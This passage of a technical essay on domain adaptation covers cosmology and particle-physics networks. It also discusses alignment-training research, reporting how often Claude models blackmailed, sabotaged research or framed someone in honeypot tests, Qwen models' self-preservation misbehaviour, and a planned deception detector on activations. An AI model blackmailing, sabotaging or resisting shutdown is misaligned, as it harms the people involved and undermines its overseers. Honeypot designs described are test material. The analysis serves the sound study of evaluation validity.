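The researchers fitted the constants $\alpha$ and $A$ separately on each simulation. They then compared $Y_X$ with three networks that each take as input the temperature, the total gas mass, and the gas mass at seven distances from the centre.

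| Method | Scatter on Magneticum | Scatter on IllustrisTNG | Typical bias on IllustrisTNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y_X$, refitted on each | 7.38% | 5.39% | none, by construction |
| Plain network | 6.10% | 7.45% | about 5% too low |
| Network with scatter-augmented training | 7.83% | 8.39% | about 5% too low |
| Semi-supervised network | 7.67% | 7.59% | about 7% too low |

The plain network's 17% advantage on Magneticum and 40% disadvantage on IllustrisTNG are both relative to $Y_X$. The network's scatter grew by only 22%. The rest of the reversal comes from $Y_X$ working better on IllustrisTNG clusters. The comparison also favours $Y_X$ because it was refit using the true IllustrisTNG masses, while the networks got no such correction. With its Magneticum constants, $Y_X$ would have been biased too. Still, someone who had only Magneticum would have chosen the network, which would have been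 the wrong choice for IllustrisTNG.

To widen the second network's training data until it covered IllustrisTNG, the researchers made altered copies of the Magneticum clusters, moving each one's temperature and gas mass closer to or further from the average for its mass. The bias stayed the same and the scatter grew on both simulations, probably because the copies only scaled each cluster's gas profile up or down, while the two simulations differ in the profile's shape. In Magneticum, clusters with unusually dense cores tend to have dense outskirts too, but in IllustrisTNG their outskirts tend to be thin.

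The semi-supervised network also trained on the IllustrisTNG clusters, but without their masses. Its encoder compresses each cluster to three numbers. One branch reconstructs the inputs from these numbers and was trained on clusters from both simulations, while another estimates the mass and was trained only on Magneticum clusters. The two sets of clusters overlapped almost completely in the compressed space, and the scatter in the mass estimates was nearly the same on both. The result on Magneticum was therefore a good guide to the scatter on IllustrisTNG, though not to the bias. But the network's estimates were worse than those from $Y_X$ on both simulations, so aligning the domains was not enough to make them good.

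### When varied training covers reality

Scatter augmentation is an example of what roboticists call domain randomisation and cosmologists call marginalising over nuisance parameters. If nobody knows the true value of some setting in a simulator, run the simulator with many values and train on all the results. Let $z$ be such a setting, for instance the strength of supernova explosions, chosen independently of the quantity of interest $y$. The network then learns approximately

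$$p_s(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y)\int p(x\mid y,z)\,p_s(z)\,dz$$

The integral averages over the values of $z$ in the training set. If the real data match the simulator at some value of $z$ within that range, the training set contains examples like them, and the network's error bars allow for the uncertainty about $z$. If no value of $z$ reproduces the real data, the formula provides no guarantee, no matter how wide the range is.

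*Neural networks as optimal estimators to marginalize over baryonic effects* (2020) shows the favourable case, in which the test data have the same kind of distortion as the training data. The researchers made artificial maps of matter and distorted the small scales by varying amounts, to crudely imitate the effects of gas and stars (baryonic effects). A network trained on these maps was about as accurate as theory allows, though less accurate than one trained and tested on undistorted maps, because the distortion destroys information. *The DAWES review 10* (2022) points out that this success did not imply that the method would work with a different baryonic model.

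### Results from the CAMELS simulations

CAMELS is a collection of thousands of simulated boxes of the universe, most about 120 million light-years across. Each of its several suites has its own code and subgrid physics. Within a suite, the simulations differ in cosmological parameters and in the strength of feedback, the energy that supernovae and black holes put into the surrounding gas. The usual task is to estimate $\Omega_m$, the density of matter, and $\sigma_8$, which measures how strongly matter clumps.

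Varying the feedback within one simulation suite is often not enough to make a network accurate on another. In *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs* (2022), networks trained on many feedback settings in IllustrisTNG overestimated $\Omega_m$ on SIMBA galaxies, and networks trained on SIMBA underestimated it on IllustrisTNG. A SIMBA box contains about 1,200 galaxies on average and an IllustrisTNG box about 700, so the difference in galaxy count alone could cause these errors.

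*Robust field-level likelihood-free inference with galaxies* (de Santi, Shao et al., 2023) reports more success with a network trained on the Astrid suite. The network used only the galaxies' positions and their velocities along one direction. Its average error on $\Omega_m$ was 11.8% for Astrid and between 4.0% and 13.1% for data from four other codes. The same kind of network trained on IllustrisTNG or SIMBA did not transfer well. The researchers attributed the Astrid network's success to the variety in its training data, where the number of galaxies per box ranges from 30 to 5,000.

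They also trained a network on a set of IllustrisTNG simulations that varied 28 parameters instead of the usual six, and it too did poorly on the other codes. Varying more parameters evidently doesn't guarantee a wide enough range of results. It can also make predictions less accurate. In *The CAMELS project*, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained and tested a network on maps from the 28-parameter set. Its error on $\sigma_8$ was 6.0%, compared with 2.4% for the six-parameter set. The error on $\Omega_m$ hardly changed.

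More detailed inputs can make overspecialisation worse. When de Santi and colleagues added each galaxy's stellar mass to the inputs, the error fell to 9.6% on Astrid but rose to between 10.7% and 20.7% on the other codes. Some scores improved on Magneticum, and they note that if they had tested only on Astrid and Magneticum, they could have concluded that the new network was better overall.

Something similar had already happened with two other simulators. Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, trained a network on maps of total matter from IllustrisTNG. Its errors were 3.4% for $\Omega_m$ and 2.4% for $\sigma_8$ on IllustrisTNG, and 3.9% and 2.6% on SIMBA. Training on SIMBA and testing on IllustrisTNG worked just as well. A network trained on simulations without gas or stars failed on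 the full ones, which ruled out the explanation that feedback hardly affects such maps. The researchers concluded that the method seemed robust.

Two years later, Ni and colleagues ran the IllustrisTNG network on Astrid. It still estimated $\Omega_m$ correctly, but its estimates of $\sigma_8$ were biased, and similarly biased on Magneticum. Astrid's maps look more like those from IllustrisTNG than SIMBA's do. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE* (2025) compared hydrogen maps from the four suites and also found SIMBA to be the outlier. So a network can work on the simulator that looks most different from its training data and fail on one that looks similar. Ni and colleagues suspect that the network relied on some complex feature, possibly a numerical one, that IllustrisTNG and SIMBA happen to share.

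They also trained a network on gas temperature maps from both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. It did well on those two suites, and on Astrid it beat networks trained on either one alone. But its estimates of $\sigma_8$ for Astrid were still poor. Ni and colleagues warn against simply adding more suites and suggest designing networks to ignore features specific to each.

### How far to trust the drop

The codes in CAMELS may be less independent than they look. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, point out that in IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid, the winds leaving a galaxy depend on properties of the whole galaxy or its halo. The developers of these models also tuned the feedback to match similar observations of the nearby universe. In the new CROCODILE suite, supernova feedback depends on the local gas, and its strength comes from detailed simulations of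 the bubbles that supernovae blow.

Nagamine and colleagues took a network trained on 1,024 IllustrisTNG simulations, in which 35 parameters varied, and ran it unchanged on 201 CROCODILE simulations. The typical error on $\Omega_m$ rose from 0.035 to 0.132, no better than always guessing the average. Most of the increase came from 46 simulations with more galaxies than any in the training set. Without those, the error was 0.053.

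The error bars failed more badly. The average squared error, divided by the variance the network predicts, should be about 1. It was 30 for $\Omega_m$ and 25 for $\sigma_8$. Counting galaxies would have flagged the 46 simulations outside the training range, but not the rest of the problem, because the ratio for $\sigma_8$ was still 22 within the range.

Milder failures are harder to notice. Baldwin, Genel and Villaescusa-Navarro (2026), in *Inductive Biases in Field-Level Cosmological Inference from Galaxy Catalogs*, trained a network on Astrid to give intervals that should contain the true $\Omega_m$ 68.3% of the time. The intervals contained it 65.6% of the time on new Astrid boxes, but only 49.1% of the time on the 28-parameter IllustrisTNG set.

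The network that failed so badly was only slightly biased on 27 CROCODILE simulations with standard settings, and its error bars were about right. The large errors came from a test set that includes extreme settings, such as very weak supernovae, and the real universe is probably closer to the standard ones. Testing on a held-out simulator can therefore overstate the risk, rather than give a lower bound on it, if the simulator covers a wider range of conditions than could occur in reality.

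Testing on a held-out simulator can also understate the risk. Magneticum and IllustrisTNG share a basic model of star formation, and the CAMELS galaxy tests all use exact velocities, which no survey can measure. The lower bound is best treated as a rule of thumb that applies when the held-out simulator is about as plausible as the training one.

### Held-out tests in *Teaching Claude Why*

A developer can test alignment training the same way, by training on one kind of synthetic environment and testing on another. Kutasov and colleagues compared several training sets for Claude Sonnet 4. They mainly measured how often, on average, the model misbehaved in three honeypots, which are tests that give it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training set sizes are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

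| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, answers with better reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

In the similar honeypots, as in the tests, the assistant has a strong goal and finds an unethical way to achieve it. To get answers with better reasons, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instructions before training and kept the answers. The assistant refuses the unethical option in both versions of the training data, but it is more likely to explain why in the version written with the added instructions. These reasons are in the answer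 itself, because the researchers had turned off the separate reasoning that some models do before answering.

In the difficult-advice set, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be allowed to affect without human approval. The assistant declines to name a figure, says the decision belongs to several teams, and suggests ways to speed up approval. The assistant has no tools, and nobody threatens to shut it down.

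The advice set matched the largest honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score on an automated audit. Much of this advantage could come from better answers rather than from training further from the test. Claude rewrote every answer in the advice set, but not those in the honeypot set, using the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended character. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. A fair test of whether distance helps would apply the same rewriting to the honeypot answers.

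The evidence that honeypot training overspecialises is somewhat stronger. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of honeypot training either.

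The documents about Claude's constitution resemble the tests even less. They imitate formats such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and the full set has over 300 million tokens. Training on it, with some fictional stories included, cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, and a version that emphasized stories more reached the 19% mentioned earlier. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only blackmail and start from a different model. In a smaller model, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, and the two kinds of training worked better together than either did alone.

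The closest thing to domain randomisation is a change the researchers made to their reinforcement-learning environments. In the original environments, a user makes a harmful request in a plain chat. The researchers kept the request but added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task, and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Tools are a nuisance variable here because their presence doesn't affect whether a request is harmful, and Claude 4's safety training had hardly varied them. Scores on the honeypots improved faster during training when the new environments were included. The researchers call the improvement small but significant. The result is encouraging, but the researchers already suspected that the absence of tools was the problem. The cluster study shows what can happen when the guess about what to vary is wrong.

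### Why the same examples can teach different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why documents help. Examples of good behaviour usually fit several principles, and the examples don't determine which one the model learns. To demonstrate this, they first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explain certain tastes in cheese by a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explain the same tastes by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses those tastes, for example by preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

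Overspecialisation in physics has a similar cause. A real law and a quirk of the simulator can both fit the training data, and telling them apart requires data from another source. The developer of a language model can at least try to explain to the model which of the two to learn, which a cosmologist can't do with a network.

In a more realistic test, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two Qwen models on documents about self-preservation and then on simple conversations. Misbehaviour in agentic honeypots fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much. Explanations may not be essential, though, because a specification with more detailed rules and no explanations also led to better behaviour than a short list of rules.

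### When one model family writes both sets

Kutasov and colleagues took the important precaution of using models that had finished their original training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have learned it from the internet. But the tests are otherwise less separate from the training data than they look.

The researchers produced the advice set by starting from a summary of the failure they were worried about, a model willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. So although the advice conversations don't resemble the honeypots, the researchers aimed them at the same behaviour. They also tried many versions of the data and compared them by their honeypot scores. Similarly, if a cosmologist picked the best of twenty networks by its error on IllustrisTNG, IllustrisTNG would no longer be a held-out simulator, and the chosen network's error on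 it would somewhat underestimate its error on a new simulator.

Claude also did most of the writing. It invented the training scenarios, drafted and rewrote the answers, and scored the documents. It had such obvious habits that the researchers had to ask for fewer system prompts beginning "You are" and fewer users who introduce themselves by name. They also banned a list of common names, the first of which is Chen. One of the employees in the blackmail test is called David Chen. Such habits are like a simulator's numerical quirks. If the training and test scenarios share them, a model could learn to behave well only in scenarios written in Claude's style, and the test would not reveal it.

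Changing the names, companies and plots but keeping the same writer doesn't solve this. It is like rerunning a simulation with a different random seed, which measures only chance variation. Having another developer's model write the test is better, but the models learned from much of the same text, just as several galaxy simulations were tuned to similar observations. The example of IllustrisTNG and SIMBA also suggests using more than one other writer.

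A greater change would be to start from different material, as CROCODILE did. People who have not read the constitution or the description of the failure could write scenarios, perhaps based on real incidents at companies. At least one test made from such scenarios should not be used to choose the training data.

The grading needs the same care. In CAMELS, $\Omega_m$ means the same thing in every suite, but the feedback parameters have the same names and different meanings. As a result, the network of Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues could estimate the strength of supernova feedback in the suite it was trained on but failed completely on the other. "Misbehaviour" could have a shared meaning, like $\Omega_m$, or one that varies between developers, like the feedback parameters. Two developers would agree that blackmail counts, but they might not agree about an assistant that reports fraud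 to the authorities without permission. If they grade such cases differently, a model can appear to get worse on the second developer's test even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

A direct check would be to have two model families each write a training set and a test set, then try all four pairings of training and test set with the same target model and human graders. If training on one family's scenarios reduces misbehaviour about equally on both tests, the improvement doesn't depend on that family's style. If it reduces misbehaviour only on the test written by the same family, the model has overspecialised to that family's style.

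## Training a model to ignore what separates simulation from reality

Varying the training simulations helps only if someone guesses correctly what to vary. Domain adaptation instead adds unlabeled real examples to the training data and pushes the network towards internal features that work for both simulated and real examples. The best-known kind, adversarial adaptation, trains a second network to distinguish simulated examples from real ones using those features, and trains the first network to make this as hard as possible.

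### Gradient reversal

The standard design comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015). A feature extractor turns each input $x$ into a list of numbers, called features. A label predictor uses the features to estimate $y$, and a domain classifier uses the same features to estimate whether $x$ came from the source or the target domain.

Let $L_y$ be the loss (the penalty for errors) of the label predictor and $L_d$ that of the domain classifier. With $n$ labelled source examples $S$ and $n'$ unlabelled target examples $T$, the overall objective is

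$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}L_y^{i}-\lambda\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}L_d^{i}+\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{j\in T}L_d^{j}\right)$$

Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label predictor to minimize $E$, and the domain classifier to maximize it. Because $L_d$ has a minus sign in $E$, the domain classifier learns to tell the two domains apart while the feature extractor learns to make them harder to tell apart. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the feature extractor gives to this goal relative to predicting the source labels correctly.

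Neural networks learn by working backwards from the loss to find how a small change in each weight would affect it. Ganin and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the features forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient. If $\theta$ stands for the feature extractor's weights and $\mu$ for the step size, each update is

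$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta}\right)$$

The rest of the training is ordinary, so researchers can add the method to almost any network. In a small demonstration, the source data formed two interlocking crescents, one for each label, and the target data were the same crescents rotated 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while the adversarial network classified them all correctly without using any of their labels in training.

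### The Ben-David bound

The method's justification is the Ben-David bound, a theorem named after the computer scientist Shai Ben-David. It sets an upper limit on error in the target domain.

Take a predictor $h$ with error rates $e_s(h)$ and $e_t(h)$ on the source and target domains. Let $h^*$ be the predictor with the smallest total error on both, and call that total $e^*$. On the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree:

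$$e_t(h)\le e_t(h^*)+\Pr\nolimits_t(h\neq h^*)$$

Let $D$ be the most that the rate of disagreement between any two predictors can differ between the domains. The two predictors then disagree on the target domain at most $D$ more often than on the source domain, and there they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong:

$$\Pr\nolimits_t(h\neq h^*)\le \Pr\nolimits_s(h\neq h^*)+D\le e_s(h)+e_s(h^*)+D$$

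Putting these together gives

$$e_t(h)\le e_s(h)+D+e^*$$

The full theorem adds a term for the finite number of examples.

Source labels are enough to measure $e_s(h)$. Unlabelled data give a rough estimate of $D$. If a domain classifier has accuracy $a$ on equal numbers of examples from each domain, the estimate is $2a-1$, which is 0.12 for the classifier with 56% accuracy in the earlier example. Adversarial adaptation tries to reduce both $e_s(h)$ and $D$, but $e^*$ also depends on the features and can't be measured without target labels.

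*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which this last term ruins the result. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −½ are positive. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" makes no errors in either domain. If the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both sets of features are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are perfectly aligned. But the source positives are now above ½ and the target positives are below it, so each feature value has opposite labels in the two domains, and a predictor that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

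The bound still holds here, but it guarantees nothing because $e^*$ has risen from 0 to 1. Half of the examples are positive in both domains, so alignment can fail even without label shift.

### Tau leptons and a control region

The CMS Collaboration used gradient reversal in version 2.5 of DeepTau, its network for identifying tau leptons. DeepTau scores each candidate from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that look more like a tau than a jet. The previous version was trained only on simulations, and its scores on simulated and real data differed more and more towards the top of the range, which matters most to physicists because the sample contains the fewest jets there. According to *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation*, dropping all the badly simulated inputs would have lost too much information, and the errors were hard to correct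 one by one because they involved combinations of many inputs.

For the adaptation, the collaboration needed real data that contained mostly taus, so it used a control region, a selection of real data whose composition is known well enough to check or correct the simulation. The selected collisions look like a Z boson decaying into two taus, one of which produces a muon and the other hadrons. Simulations suggest that 76% of the selected tau candidates are real taus.

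The collaboration first trained the network on simulated candidates alone, then added the domain classifier, which learned to separate real from simulated candidates in the control region. The label loss still came only from the standard simulated training set. The collaboration gave the reversed gradient ten times the weight of the ordinary one. It chose this weight by comparing the domain classifier's outputs on real and simulated data while monitoring how well the network identified taus.

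In the highest bin of the score, the disagreement between the real and simulated numbers of candidates fell from 17.4% to 0.9%. However, the collaboration measured this improvement on the same 2018 control data it had used for the adaptation. The 2022 data were collected at a higher collision energy, with more pileup and the detector in a different condition. Agreement in the top bins also improved noticeably on these data, but clear differences remained. The collaboration expects that retraining with 2022 data would remove most of them.

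Adaptation probably had a drawback as well. At high momentum and strict thresholds, the new version is slightly worse than the old one at rejecting electrons and muons. The collaboration thinks this is because adaptation made the network rely less on some features that help with rejection but differ between simulation and reality. The new version mistakes 30–50% fewer jets for taus, but the collaboration credits that to a better training set and tuning.

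The choice of control region probably did much to make the method safe. The simulated sample copies the mixture of taus and jets that physicists expect in the real selection, so the domain classifier has little label shift to pick up. But the 76% is itself an estimate from simulation, and if the true share were lower, the adaptation would tend to hide part of the difference by distorting the scores. Even with adaptation, the collaboration still measures scale factors, which correct for the remaining difference in efficiency.

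### Galaxy images and simulated universes

In the galaxy study by Brauer and colleagues, an adversarial network reached 86.5% accuracy on real images, and the best version trained with a distance penalty reached 87.3%. These figures overstate how well the networks recognise all three types of galaxy, because most of the galaxies are spirals and a network can be quite accurate while getting many of the rarer types wrong. The macro-F1 score, which counts each type equally and penalises both missed galaxies and false identifications, rose from 0.298 without adaptation to 0.626 with the distance penalty. The 87.3% is also the highest accuracy reached during training, at epoch 197 of 200, and finding that peak required the volunteers' labels, which a real application wouldn't have.

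The researchers point out that matching whole batches of images can align spirals with ellipticals if the simulated and real sets contain different proportions of them. They added a penalty that concentrates on the simulated galaxies with no close match among the real ones. They report that it helped, though it still has no information about which real galaxies are spirals.

Adversarial training can also make a network ignore differences between simulators, without any data from the domain where it will be applied. In *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle*, Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) trained a network on hydrogen maps from two CAMELS suites, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. They penalized the network when a classifier could identify the suite from its features, and added a second penalty that made the network compress its input. The classifier's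 AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.53.

Some useful information went too. On IllustrisTNG, the error on $\sigma_8$ rose from 4.2% to 7.4%, and on SIMBA from 4.9% to 7.9%. The error on $\Omega_m$ hardly changed. On two suites that the network had never seen, Astrid and EAGLE, the researchers report an average improvement of about 17% for $\Omega_m$ and 38% for $\sigma_8$ in their best model. The averages over many training runs are less impressive:

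| Test suite | Error on $\Omega_m$, ordinary | Error on $\Omega_m$, adversarial | Error on $\sigma_8$, ordinary | Error on $\sigma_8$, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 15.7% | 14.1% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| EAGLE | 16.9% | 17.9% | 12.7% | 11.8% |

Part of the discrepancy arises because the ordinary network in the headline comparison had a $\sigma_8$ error of 20.2% on Astrid, well above the 14.5% average for such networks, which made the adversarial one look better. The more reliable gain is in the bias on $\sigma_8$, which fell on average from 0.13 to 0.02 on Astrid and from 0.09 to 0.02 on EAGLE.

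When Jo and colleagues increased the weight of the two penalties, errors on the training suites rose steadily. Errors on the unseen suites fell at first and then rose, so an intermediate weight worked best, but finding it required the right answers for the unseen suites.

### An air-shower benchmark with one mismatch at a time

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, built a small artificial benchmark to test which kinds of mismatch adversarial adaptation can handle. A cosmic ray hitting the atmosphere sets off a shower of particles. In the benchmark, nine detectors in a square grid record each shower, and a network estimates the cosmic ray's energy from their signals. The "real" showers are also simulated, with deliberate changes, so Kharuk can check every estimate against the true energy.

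The energies span a factor of ten, which Kharuk puts on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. Physicists usually run such experiments to measure the spectrum, meaning how many showers arrive at each energy, so the main score is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true spectra of the real events. A perfect simulation gives 0.003. A distance of 0.055 corresponds to shifting each energy by about 13%.

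The network learns to estimate energies from 40,000 labelled simulated events spread evenly over the energy range. The domain classifier compares 30,000 unlabelled real events with a separate set of 30,000 simulated ones, whose spectrum is the physicist's guess at the real one.

| What differs between simulation and "reality" | Distance without adaptation | Distance with adversarial adaptation |
|---|---|---|
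| Shape of the recorded pulse | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| How fast the signal weakens with distance | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum only | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Weakening with distance and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 |

The energy depends only on the pulse's total area, which is the same in both domains, so the pulse's shape is a nuisance variable. An ordinary network still uses details of the shape. Adaptation stopped the network from using them, and it worked over a wide range of adaptation strengths.

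The simulation has the wrong physics for how the signal weakens with distance. In the benchmark's real domain, the signal falls off more steeply, especially at high energy, so the same energy produces different data. Adaptation can still succeed because the network can infer both the shower's strength and the steepness of the falloff from nine detectors at different distances. It can then allow for the steepness in each event. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this because the steepness never varies in the simulation, but the domain loss penalises the simpler method that works only in simulation.

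To allow for the steepness, a network needs features that encode it, and those features will differ between the domains because the steepness does. After training, Kharuk froze the network and fitted a new, simple domain classifier to its features. This classifier was 83% accurate without adaptation and 94% accurate after successful adaptation. The domain classifier used during training ended up with the same loss as random guessing, whether or not the adaptation had worked. In the galaxy study, by contrast, better predictions came with less separable features, and the galaxy-cluster network discussed earlier aligned its two domains without improving its mass estimates. Feature separability is therefore a poor guide to whether adaptation has worked. Kharuk's explanation is that the predictions have to be reliable in both domains, but the features don't have to be identical.

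When only the spectrum differed, the unadapted network was already as good as possible. Adaptation made it worse by pulling the predicted spectrum towards the physicist's guess. This bias was small at moderate adaptation strength, but at three times that strength training collapsed and the predicted energies became meaningless.

Kharuk proposes a reconstruction test for deciding whether to adapt at all. The test trains an autoencoder on simulated events and compares its average error on real events with its error on new simulated ones. The ratio was 1.0 when only the spectrum differed and about 20 for either of the other two mismatches. In the weak-lensing contest described earlier, an autoencoder detected only about an eighth of the foreign maps. But it had to classify maps one at a time, whereas Kharuk's test averages over thousands of events, and the changes were large and deliberate.

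The test would miss one kind of fault that the benchmark doesn't include. Suppose the real detectors all recorded 10% less signal than the simulated ones. Each shower would look exactly like a slightly weaker one, so the autoencoder would reconstruct it well. The ratio would be close to 1, which under this test is a reason not to adapt the model, and every energy estimate would be about 10% too low. No method that uses only these unlabelled signals could distinguish such a fault from a real difference in the spectrum.

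### When several mismatches occur together

Adversarial adaptation handled both the pulse shape and the weakening with distance, reaching a distance of 0.009. It worked best with a single domain classifier that received data from all nine detectors. The result was three times worse when the pulse signals went instead to a classifier that received data from one detector at a time. Data from one detector can't distinguish a weak shower nearby from a strong one that has weakened with distance, so training against this classifier removed information that the network needed to estimate the energy.

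When the spectrum was wrong as well as the weakening, adaptation at its best was no better than doing nothing. The unadapted network squeezed its energy estimates into too narrow a range, and the adapted one stretched them too far. Pure label shift looked harmless because real events then look just like simulated ones. Any distortion of their energy estimates also raises the loss on the labelled simulated events, so training discourages it. Once the real events look different, the network can distort their energy estimates without affecting that loss.

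Kharuk's remedy is to reweight the simulated events so that the domain classifier sees the same spectrum in both domains:

1. Train for one epoch, or pass through the data, with all weights equal to 1.
2. Use the network to estimate the energies of the real events and of the simulated events in the adaptation set.
3. Sort both into ten energy bins.
4. Give each simulated event in bin $b$ the weight $w_b$, which is the share of real events in that bin divided by the share of simulated ones:

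$$w_b=\frac{\hat p_t(b)}{\hat p_s(b)}$$

5. Train for another epoch with these weights in the domain loss, and repeat, smoothing the weights so that they don't jump about.

The domain classifier can then use only the remaining differences, which are the ones that need correcting.

When the weakening was wrong and the guessed spectrum was far from the truth, the reweighted method did better than the standard one. At the largest difference tested between the guessed and true spectra, its distance was 0.03 to 0.09, compared with 0.09 to 0.29 for the standard method. When the guessed spectrum was right, the reweighted method was usually worse, at about 0.05 compared with 0.008 to 0.030, because the weights add noise.

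The weights also depend on the energies that need correcting. If the signal weakens more slowly than in the simulation, the network overestimates energies. The weights then favour high-energy simulated events, which reinforces the error. In one such test, the distance grew from 0.05 to 0.09 as the guessed spectrum got worse, but the process stayed stable.

With all three mismatches present, the unadapted network scored 0.07 or 0.08, depending on the direction of the weakening error. In the hardest case, the reweighted method did worse than no adaptation, at about 0.12, and the standard method did several times worse than no adaptation. Kharuk then used the predicted spectrum as the new guess, generated a new adaptation set from it and trained again. A few rounds of this cut the distance from 0.113 to 0.045, but in an easier case they raised it slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062.

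Another design did best when the pulse shape and the spectrum were both wrong. The part of the network that reads single pulses trains first, with adaptation but without energy labels, so that part never learns to estimate the energy. The rest of the network then trains on its output. The distance was about 0.01 after one or two rounds of updating the guessed spectrum, compared with 0.057 without adaptation. This works because the pulse shape can be seen from a single detector, so it wouldn't work for the weakening with distance.

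### Choosing the strength without right answers

The result can depend sharply on $\lambda$, and nobody can pick the value that gives the best answers on real data. Kharuk compared four possible substitutes for the true error on the case with two conditional shifts, measuring how closely each one's ranking of the settings matched the ranking by true error. A perfect match scores +1.

| Quantity | Agreement with the true ranking |
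|---|---|
| How poorly a new classifier separates the domains | +0.3 |
| How similar the features are at the same predicted energy | +0.77 |
| How stable one network's predictions are under small changes to the input | −0.4 to −0.7 |
| How closely networks with different random starts agree | +1.00 |

Stability was misleading because a network that always predicts the same narrow, wrong spectrum is perfectly stable. Separately trained networks are less likely to agree by accident. Kharuk measures this agreement by training five copies that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights, and computing the average Wasserstein distance between their predicted spectra.

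The smallest spread can be the wrong choice, because all five copies also agree when $\lambda$ is close to zero and adaptation has had no effect. As $\lambda$ rises, the copies scatter, come together again, and then scatter once more as training becomes unstable. Kharuk's rule is to discard settings in which training often damaged accuracy on the labelled events, then choose the one with the smallest spread after the first peak. In every case studied, the chosen setting was within 25% of the best available.

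That is a strong result for a method that uses no correct answers, but all the evidence comes from one toy experiment with 23,500 trainable weights. Copies of a network can also agree on the same wrong answer. For example, a detector that recorded 10% too little signal would bias all five in the same way.

### Why label shift is dangerous

Simple arithmetic explains the damage from label shift. Suppose adaptation succeeds completely, so the features have the same distribution in both domains. A predictor that uses only the features then labels the same share of examples positive in both. Let $q$ be that share, and let $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ be the true shares of positives in the source and target domains.

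In either domain, $q$ equals the true share, minus the positives that the predictor misses, plus the negatives that it wrongly calls positive. The gap between $q$ and the true share therefore can't exceed the error rate:

$$|q-\pi_s|\le e_s,\qquad |q-\pi_t|\le e_t$$

Adding these gives

$$e_s+e_t\;\ge\;|q-\pi_s|+|q-\pi_t|\;\ge\;|\pi_s-\pi_t|$$

Suppose the features are perfectly aligned, and half the source examples are positive but only 10% of the target examples are. The error rates on source and target must then add up to at least 40 percentage points. For example, a predictor that makes no errors on the source calls half the target examples positive, so at least 40% of all target examples are false positives. Likewise, with perfectly aligned features, the energies predicted for Kharuk's real events would follow the guessed spectrum, whatever the true one was.

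If the alignment is only partial, the minimum is smaller. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference that any rule based on the features can find between the domains. The shares of positive predictions can then differ by at most $\delta$, so

$$e_s+e_t\ge|\pi_s-\pi_t|-\delta$$

In this example, a network can get every label right only if $\delta$ is at least 0.4. By the earlier formula, a domain classifier that sees equal numbers of examples from each domain could then be right at least 70% of the time. Such a network must therefore leave the domains quite easy to tell apart, so training that pushes the domain classifier down to 50% works against accuracy.

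Zhao and colleagues prove a more general but weaker bound, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. For shares of 50% and 10% and perfect alignment, it gives a minimum of only about 7 points. They also trained adversarial networks to transfer between three sets of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. Accuracy on the target images rose quickly, in fewer than 10 iterations, then slowly declined even though accuracy on the source images kept improving.

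*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that learn such features "fundamentally flawed" when the label frequencies differ. This is true when alignment is complete. In practice, training stops at a compromise between the two losses. The small bias in Kharuk's results under a pure label shift shows that this compromise can be tolerable, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will be.

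### A deception detector

Suppose developers build a classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and flags deceptive replies. Real examples are scarce, so they train it on synthetic cases, half of them deceptive. In deployment, 1% of replies are deceptive, or 100 out of 10,000. All the numbers in this example are invented.

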